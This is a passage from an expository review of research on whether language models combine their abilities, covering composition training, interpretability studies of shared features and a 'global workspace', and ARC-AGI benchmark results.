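More recent experiments examine whether training can teach a model to combine abilities. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a practical difficulty in reinforcement learning. The training procedure compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves. In the paper's experiment, about three-quarters of the 12,000 mathematics problems used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually became useless for this reason.

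Their solution is to link easy problems into harder ones. In their example, the answer to one problem is 7, and a second problem contains the number 1. They call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The final answer is still that of the second problem, but the model needs the first result to reach it. They can repeat the procedure to make chains of three or more problems.

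The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests of ordinary, unlinked questions after different kinds of training. Each of the three modified versions was trained on about 12,000 problems.

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1 |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8 |
| Linked problems, with the intermediate answer supplied | 28.0 |
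| Linked problems | 30.3 |

Training improved when the two problems in a prompt were linked, but got worse when they were merely placed together. The benefit disappeared when the prompt supplied the intermediate answer. Xu, Bai and colleagues conclude that, to benefit, the model has to find that answer and use it. Their conclusion is plausible, but supplying the answer also makes the problem easy again, so the benefit may partly come from practice on harder problems rather than practice at linking. The gain was bigger with larger models, reaching 11.5 points for a model with 30 billion parameters.

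Tests on chains of three problems give more direct evidence of composition. After training on linked pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4 per cent of these chains, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary training. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. The models also seem to have used the links, since they got an intermediate answer wrong but the final answer right in only 0.43 per cent of the attempts the researchers analysed.

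Reinforcement learning on unlinked problems can also help with linked ones. After this training, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 2.3 points on ordinary mathematics problems and by 6.6 points on linked pairs. If success on the two halves of a pair is independent, a gain of 2.3 points on each should raise the rate of solving both by at most about 4.5 points. The remaining gain, roughly two points or more, may come from better linking, but it is small enough to be chance.

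### Practising the parts or the whole

Developers would save a lot of work if they could train each skill separately and rely on the model to combine them. He and colleagues tested this with operations on data structures, which are the ways programs organize stored information. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert one number in a list. A combined problem might ask it to insert a number, delete another and insert a third, applying each operation to the result of the previous one. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on single-skill problems and another on combined problems, for the same number of steps.

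The copy that practised single operations usually got better at them but hardly improved on the combined problems, while the copy that practised combined problems improved on both. The difference was larger when problems mixed insertions with deletions than when they repeated one operation, and largest when the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. Models from two other families showed the same pattern on the mixed problems.

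Part of this could be because a small weakness in a single skill becomes a large one over a chain of operations. A model that performs an operation correctly 99 per cent of the time completes 30 in a row about 74 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent it completes them only 21 per cent of the time. Combined problems also provide more practice per problem, because each contains several operations. Neither explanation fits the branching problems well. All the copies were already close to perfect on the single skills in those problems, yet the copy that had practised them separately fell to almost zero on the larger combined problems.

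Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, had reached a similar conclusion in June using invented functions that change strings of letters. Their model first learned by imitating worked solutions to problems with three functions in a row. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function problems, and tested it on unfamiliar combinations of four. After imitation alone, the model scored 4.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning on three-function problems raised it to 42.6 per cent.

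In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning problems. Restoring them as isolated exercises helped little with longer combinations, but restoring them within combinations recovered much of the lost performance. They describe knowing the individual skills as necessary but not sufficient.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to show the opposite, that developers should teach the separate skills first. The researchers created biographies of fictional people and asked questions that require both a fact the model learned in training and one supplied in the prompt. For example, to name the occupation of an editor's business partner, a model might read in the prompt who the editor is and recall from training who her partner is. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters.

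One study compared two kinds of imitation training. The first model trained separately on recalling facts and on reading them from a prompt, while the second trained on questions that required both skills. Both models were then tested on questions that required both.

| Imitation training | Familiar patterns | New combinations of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
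|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

A relation here is a link such as "business partner of". Cheng and colleagues interpret the drop from 90 to 18 per cent as a sign that the second model had memorised patterns. But it still answered 76 per cent of the questions that combined familiar relations in a new way, which memorised patterns alone would not explain. Its weakness was with relations it had never practised using.

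The researchers then trained both models with reinforcement learning on combined questions. The model that had learned the separate skills improved greatly and did better on the unpractised relations, while the one that had imitated combined questions gained almost nothing. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well either.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we compare the training stages. Cheng and colleagues taught separate skills first, but also used combined problems for the reinforcement learning. Neither group found that a model with the separate skills could combine them reliably without such practice. Kong and colleagues also agree that the model needs the skills before reinforcement learning. When they left four functions out of the imitation stage, the model's final score on unfamiliar three-function problems was 36 per cent instead of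 55.

The results of the two studies still differ on the imitation stage. Kong and colleagues got better results when the model imitated combinations, while Cheng and colleagues got better results when it imitated separate skills. One possible reason is that, in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the model that had imitated combined questions apparently went on to practise more questions of the same kind. Kong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helps least with unfamiliar combinations when the model has already imitated the problems it practises, and most when the imitation and practice problems do not overlap. The tasks also differ, since the biographies require a model to memorise thousands of facts and the string functions do not.

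The small success of ordinary training in *Composition-RL* is compatible with these results. A typical mathematics problem has several steps, so a model that practises such problems is practising combinations, which it doesn't do when it inserts one number in a list. A pilot study by He and colleagues on tasks that use software tools found preliminary evidence of the same pattern, but their main experiments and the other two studies use small models and artificial problems. A commercial model has probably practised so many combinations that it is hard to tell which are new to it.

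### Ten questions in one prompt

A model can also do worse simply because it has several unrelated tasks to do at once. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (October 2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, measured this by putting 3 to 20 independent questions in one prompt. For each model, they chose questions that it had answered correctly three times out of three when each was asked alone. They then measured its accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs, so that lucky answers during selection would not exaggerate the loss.

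Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy per question when it was given ten questions at once from GPQA-Diamond, an advanced science test, at medium reasoning effort. If its accuracy fell from 100 to 93 per cent and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right slightly less than half of the time. When the questions came in groups of six from the whole test, including ones it could not reliably answer, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 89.5 to 88.7 per cent (the figures are rounded). Accuracy fell far more for some small open models, including one with 7 billion parameters that dropped from 49.1 to 23.6 per cent in groups of six.

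The likely cause is that models think less about each question when there are more of them. In open models, whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the number of tokens spent on each question fell roughly according to

tokens in a group of k ÷ tokens alone ≈ kᵐ

where m was typically about −0.54. At that value, a question in a group of ten gets about 29 per cent of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy questions could spare it, and accuracy did not fall on two sets of questions that need little reasoning. The losses were concentrated in questions that had needed long reasoning to begin with. Lack of space was not the problem, since most responses used less than a quarter of the text that the model could handle.

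Li and colleagues could not examine Claude Opus 5's reasoning in the same detail, but its total output per question fell by 18 per cent when it answered questions in groups of six. When they put the vulnerable questions in smaller groups, the model produced 24 per cent less text than when it answered every question alone, and its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

Their procedure, which they call composition, is better described as bundling, because no answer feeds into another. A model can get the third question wrong without affecting the fourth. In the contract memo, by contrast, a wrong translation spoils the calculation that depends on it. A user can fix a bundling problem by asking the questions separately. Splitting the memo into separate requests would give each step the system's full effort, but the manager would then have to pass results between the steps, as with the switchboard.

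However, a combined task also bundles several pieces of work into one prompt, which can make composition look worse than it is. If the contract system's joint success rate is 0.65, below the lower limit of 0.75, the system may have failed to use its own translation, or it may have thought too little about each step. The manager could check by giving it the same three steps in one prompt, with the correct input for each. If the steps still fail more often than they did separately, bundling causes some of the loss, and any further loss in the real memo comes from the links between steps.

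### Does trained composition count as integration?

If a model can combine translation with arithmetic only after practising such combinations, one could argue that its abilities are not integrated, because combining them is just one more trained skill. There could be a great many such skills, since 40 abilities form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. If developers had to supply practice for each, they would be doing what the opposing claim says they have always done. The experiment in which Kong and colleagues restored the missing functions supports this view, because learning to combine other functions was not enough to make the missing ones work well in long combinations.

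The argument for counting composition learned through practice is that the earlier definition depends on how the finished system works, regardless of how it got there. People also need practice to combine abilities. A fluent speaker of Portuguese and English who translates badly might improve with a course in translation, and nobody would then say that her two languages were still separate. Training also doesn't have to cover every combination. Models that practised linked pairs improved on chains of three, and models that practised some combinations of string functions could solve many others.

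Both arguments depend on how widely the practice generalizes. If a model needed training on every pair of abilities, learning to combine them would add little to a list of separate skills. If practice with a few pairs taught it to use any result in any later step, it would have a general ability, and it would hardly matter that the ability came from training. The experimental results fall between these extremes. Models can apply what they learn to longer chains and new arrangements of parts they have practised combining, but they do much less well with parts they have only practised alone.

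That is enough to call the result composition, but it is weak evidence for a general ability to compose, because most of the experiments use only one kind of material. In *Composition-RL*, training on physics problems linked to mathematics problems also improved scores in law, engineering and chemistry. But those scores came from ordinary test questions, so they do not show that the model could link a legal clause to a calculation. A more informative test would be to train a model to link mathematics with physics, then ask it to translate a clause and use the result in a calculation.

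## Evidence from inside the models

Systems could use a translated clause correctly in a calculation in different ways. Suppose two systems each answer 95 per cent of questions about price clauses correctly in Portuguese, French and English. The first converts every clause into a common internal form and applies a single method to it. The second has a separate method for each language, and training happened to make all three equally accurate. The difference may never show in their answers, just as no conversation can distinguish Block's lookup machine from a system that calculates. But if an engineer disabled the method each system uses for French clauses, the first would fail in all three languages and the second only in French.

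Anyone who has a language model's parameters can read and change every number the model computes, so researchers can experiment on it with a precision that neuroscientists can rarely achieve with a person.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list in a series of layers before it predicts the next token. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because a model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that each stand for a concept.

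Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (5, 5), and the feature for "small" is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the feature is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting seven times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the strength of "small" is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. This removes the concept without changing the rest of the activation. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

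A circuit is a group of features that affect one another as a model produces an answer. To test whether a circuit matters, researchers strengthen, remove or replace a feature and observe the output. This test is essential because a feature can be present without contributing to the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, used it to form hypotheses about circuits, and tested these on the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they hypothesized that Dallas activates Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together produce Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model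 answered Sacramento. This is composition within the prediction of a single word, because the model produces an intermediate result and changing that result changes the answer. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also operated, so the model did not depend on the two steps alone.

### One meaning in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, which called for the opposite of "small". They found similar circuits in all three languages, with separate parts for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to and the language of the answer. If each language were a separately trained skill, we would expect the model to have unrelated features for "small", "petit" and "小".

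They then replaced one part at a time. Features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in French and Chinese too. These features had to be unnaturally strong, at six times their usual level, although the effect began at about four times in every language. Features for "hot", also taken from an English prompt, made the model give the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

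The researchers also measured sharing on paragraphs about many subjects, which they compared with translations. If A is the set of features active on the English text and B the set active on the French, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two texts each activate 80 features and share 60 of them, they activate 100 different features between them, so the overlap is 60/100, or 0.6. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, where the model handles particular words, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts.

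*The Same but Different*, a study of English and Chinese models, also found evidence that they use the same circuit where the two languages share a grammatical process. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found that shared representations formed even when no language was dominant. This suggests that the common form is not only English, which dominates most training data. English still has a privileged position in Haiku, where the shared features connect more directly to English words and other languages need additional features to override that default.

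This arrangement could explain how models translate between language pairs for which they saw no example translations, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig observed. A model that represents meaning separately from language needs only to keep the meaning and change the language. The arrangement is good evidence against a strict version of the claim that a model's skills are separate and merely stored in the same system. However, finding the opposite of an adjective is much easier than handling a price clause, and languages are a favourable case because a text and its translation call for nearly the same processing.

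### Facts that do not cross over

If a model stored all its knowledge in a common form, a fact learned in German would be available in Japanese. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham et al., 2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. A model that answers "Tobias Meister" in German but not in Hebrew has the fact but cannot use it in Hebrew. The benchmark has 384 such questions, each translated into the other 11 languages.

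The researchers calculated two scores. Overall success is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the test language. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the original language that the model also answers correctly in the test language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models, at 41.6 per cent, with a transfer score of 65.0. Dividing its overall success by its transfer score shows that it answered about 64 per cent of the questions correctly in the original language, then got about a third of those wrong in the test language. GPT-4o had the best transfer score, 67.0, and the four small open models ranged from 17 to 40.

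These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but greater size alone may not be enough. Among seven Qwen 2.5 models, overall success kept rising with size, but the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. The larger models had learned more facts but were not much better at transferring them.

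Transfer was much easier between languages that share a script, probably because names look the same in them. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 100 from German to Indonesian and 23.5 from Portuguese to Japanese, though neither figure is precise, since there were only 16 German questions and 28 Portuguese ones. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, describes how a model recalls facts about a person. The tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" together act as a key that retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else. If the same name in Japanese characters does not form the same key, the model may fail to retrieve a fact even though it uses the same features for basketball in both languages. Between languages that use the Latin alphabet, the model can often reuse both the key and the spelling of the answer.

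The model may also fail because it lacks the fact altogether. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues ask whether this is why models can answer a multi-step question in English but fail the same question in another language. Goldman and colleagues have some evidence that part of the problem is accessing the fact. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its transfer score from 62.3 to 70.0, though the hint did not contain the answer. When the prompt included the relevant text, overall success rose from 34.5 to 94.3 per cent.

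That last figure is the reassuring one for the furniture maker, because the contract is in the prompt and the model does not have to recall what it says. But if a clause's meaning depends on a point of Portuguese law that the model learned only from Portuguese texts, a memo in English could omit that point.

### A workspace that many processes can read

Sharing between languages shows that a model can use the same features for one task in different settings. Composition requires that different processes can use one another's results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports evidence that Anthropic's Claude models have a common format for such results.

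Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness in the human brain. According to that theory, many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences, and the question of integration does not depend on whether they do.

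Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation would change the final activation, from which the model chooses its words, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. In symbols,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final activations into scores for words gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The researchers call the activations that a few of these directions can build the J-space.

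They then tested whether the model uses these concepts without saying them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

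Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model represents the animal before it works out the number. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps would take effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive, but when he repeated the test on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts.

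The most direct test of a common format used one concept in several operations. The researchers took prompts about France's capital, language, continent and other attributes, and swapped the model's internal representation of "France" for "China" in the same way in each. If each operation used a separate representation of the country, a single swap should not redirect them all. They did the same with months, animals and number words, for a total of 16 operations and 192 trials. The correct answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens does not detect its representation of them.

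Some abilities do not depend on the workspace. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was active in the J-space both when the model answered questions about the language and when it continued the passage, so finding a feature is not enough to show what it does.

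In a broader test, researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. Scores on questions that require two linked facts fell to almost zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. Scores on translation, summaries and analogies fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

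A common format would greatly reduce the number of connections needed to combine abilities. Connecting forty abilities directly to one another would take 1,560 one-way links, but connecting them through a workspace would take only 80, one in and one out for each. A common format could also help explain why models that practise some combinations can manage others. Combinations could still fail, because a process can use the workspace in one kind of task and not in another. This fits the training experiments, in which skills practised only in isolation often failed in combination.

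The workspace is like a noticeboard in the office with a translator, a lawyer, an accountant and a writer. It lets each use the others' results, but its existence does not show that they share a talent. Gurnee and colleagues also have not shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialists. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the model's design did not separate a workspace from specialised modules; the J-space occupies the same units as everything else.

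A list of active concepts also omits how they relate to each other, and in a contract those relations matter most. For *no que exceder 3%* and *se exceder 3%*, the lens would probably show much the same words, such as "price", "rise" and "exceed", although the two clauses differ by €14,400. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show how a model binds concepts.

### Small rules and missing laws

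Within a single step, a model's method can look much less unified. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of small rules, instead of a general procedure. They classified individual units by the results each one favours. One unit, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and promotes the answer 5.

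Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one, so a model's own account can be a poor guide to its method.

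These results suggest that a model can add correctly without having learned addition as a general procedure, but they do not show that its skills are separate. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when Haiku predicted the end times of astronomical observations, the next cost in a business table and the year of a journal volume. In the journal example, replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A small rule can therefore serve many tasks, which is closer to Thomson's sampling theory, with its many shared elements, than to either a single general ability or a set of entirely separate abilities.

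The result of one small rule can also become the input to another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top in successive layers, and further interventions confirmed the order. Opus 4.5 is newer than the models in the heuristics studies, but this experiment shows only that it links the steps, not whether each step still relies on heuristics.

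Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, offer a stronger warning about inferring an underlying principle from good performance. They used a model of orbital mechanics that predicts the paths of planets accurately. A physicist can derive those paths from Newton's law, by which the force between two bodies is

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had learned anything equivalent, the researchers examined how it extrapolated from a small amount of information about forces. Its predictions did not follow Newton's law, and a search for the formula that best described them produced a nonsensical one.

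This test measures behaviour, but it is designed to reveal what produces it. It also connects internal organisation with transfer, because models that did better on such tests also did better when trained on new tasks that depend on the same principle. A model can therefore be excellent at prediction and still lack the knowledge that would make its skill useful elsewhere. It is unclear whether the result applies to a language model trained on thousands of physics textbooks. Such a model can state Newton's law, but it might not use the law when it predicts an orbit.

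### How much sharing would be enough?

The internal evidence comes from a narrow selection of models. Most of the detailed results above come from Anthropic's research on its own model, Claude. Outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Claude because they do not have its parameters, so Nanda's partial replication on Qwen is valuable. The Claude studies only cover models up to Opus 4.6, so they leave out the leading models of autumn 2026.

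The explanations are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples they published capture only a small part of the mechanism. The J-space may do much of the linking between steps, but it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in Claude's activations. Nanda thinks that the workspace idea made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results.

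Even a complete map would not settle whether a model's abilities are integrated, because researchers have not agreed how much sharing counts as integration. The amount of sharing also depends on how one counts it. In the experiment with the opposite of "small", 20 of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual (74 per cent) were active in all three languages, but only 10 (37 per cent) had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

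Disabling part of a model and measuring the effect would be more informative than counting features. Researchers could disable whatever a model uses to calculate from a price clause, then record how far its scores fall on leases, tax rules and insurance policies, in several languages. If all the scores fell by about the same amount, the model would have a shared ability for that kind of work, even if that ability consisted of many small rules. If only the score on price clauses fell, success on contracts would be a poor reason to trust the model with a lease.

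## Unfamiliar tasks and uneven ability

Outsiders cannot disable parts of a commercial model, but they can give it a task nobody prepared it for and see how quickly it learns. A Finnish lease would be only a mild test, because the model has probably read many leases and a good deal of Finnish. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which grew out of an argument that skill by itself proves little, are a much stricter test.

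### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system unlimited practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would also help in learning other things, but a strong chess program may have no such abilities.

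Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is its average contribution over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. To define the other terms, Chollet imagines the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts to practise. Experience is the relevant information it receives during practice, counting only what is new to it.

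Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the practice. Suppose a trainee learns to apply the clause *no que exceder 3%* from examples in which the index always rose by more than 3 per cent. The simplest rule that fits these examples is to subtract 3 from the rise. If the index then rises by 2 per cent, this rule cuts the buyer's price by 1 per cent, although the price should stay the same. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the simplest rule from practice needs changing. If it needed no change, the difficulty would be zero and the task would contribute nothing, however well the trainee did it.

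Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.5. The second needs experience of 0.8, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would rate the two systems equal because they reach the same skill.

Nobody can calculate the full formula for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

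A system that learned many unrelated skills from little practice would probably have a general ability to learn. If it learned only one kind of puzzle quickly, that ability could be very narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the tests based on Chollet's definition may measure only aptitude for a particular class of puzzle.

### From coloured grids to games

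Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of grids with up to 30 × 30 coloured cells. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks avoid language and assume only what Chollet believes people know from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

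The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of possible rules. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 per cent with a method that keeps training a model during the test. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. Language models without this extra reasoning still did badly in March 2026.

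ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a task may combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds to solve one. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve every one. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and receives no instructions, not even about how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones, so the games test composition as well as learning.

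The designers also had a rule for keeping the games different. If they found a single program that could play two games and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs joined together, the games were probably too similar. This rule helps prevent a simple memorised method from covering the whole test.

The score depends on the number of actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score for the level is

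(h / a)²

with an upper limit for very fast solutions. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25 per cent. Later levels have more weight, and unfinished levels score zero. Reasoning between actions is free, so the score measures how much contact with the game a system needs, which resembles the "experience" in Chollet's formula.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least some people finished each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, though for many games six or more did. The baseline for each level comes from people who completed it, so an average tester would score well below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score at 48 per cent on the public games.

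### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private set, 55 games that the public cannot see. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with what the foundation calls a Provider Adapter.

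The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains during a game. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI said in July that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarises a long game instead of dropping its oldest moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

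| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing companies. It measures how well a model learns a game when it must also choose what to write down for later use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's Standard score was 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise over Sol's.

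The Provider Adapter figure measures what the same model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Astra could work out the games, but with the Standard harness it often failed to carry what it had learned from one move to the next, so the 37-point difference does not come from an inability to understand them. This is a failure of composition, and a general memory feature largely removed it. Whether that feature counts as part of the system is a question about assembly.

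Oddly, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, as the bottom two rows show. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

Memory alone does not explain Astra's success. OpenAI had tried the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. With similar help, Astra did far better on the semi-private games, which are harder.

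With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. However, the Standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, compared with about $13 a game for a human tester before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

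ARC Prize does not call the result AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, whereas a manager who asks for a contract memo may not have decided what she wants to know. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Still, its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published with the model.

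### Did training buy the score?

By Chollet's argument, the score means less if developers achieved it through practice. The foundation's paper distinguishes two ways to practice, one of which is to train on the public games themselves. For this reason, the foundation never reports scores on those games as official results. It also made the hidden games harder and gave them different mechanics. This seems to have worked to some extent, since one competitor told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden set.

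A developer can also generate thousands of similar games and train on those, and keeping the real games secret gives much less protection against this. The foundation believes that something similar happened with the earlier tests, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC tasks use these codes, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. For such puzzles, a developer can have a model invent tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times.

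Outsiders don't know whether Astra practised on similar games. One reason to suspect it did is that it improved much more on these games than elsewhere. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse on some tests, including banking support. If Astra had simply become better at learning, one might expect a wider improvement. But this is weak evidence, because Artificial Analysis replaced the index the next day with a version that had harder tasks, and fast learning may not raise scores on an index of familiar tasks.

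Astra's behaviour during play supports the other side, because it is what we would expect from a model learning a new game. It took notes on objects, positions and rules in a shorthand that it devised for the game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, then modelled moving guards and compared its predictions with what happened. However, a model that had practised on thousands of similar games might also have learned to take such notes.

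In March, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited the persistent difficulty of ARC tasks for large neural networks to support its view that their architecture does not guarantee systematic reasoning. That difficulty has largely gone, so sceptics have lost this argument. They can still reply that reasoning and memory features are additions to the architecture, or that the task format had become familiar, but they then need another test that current systems fail.

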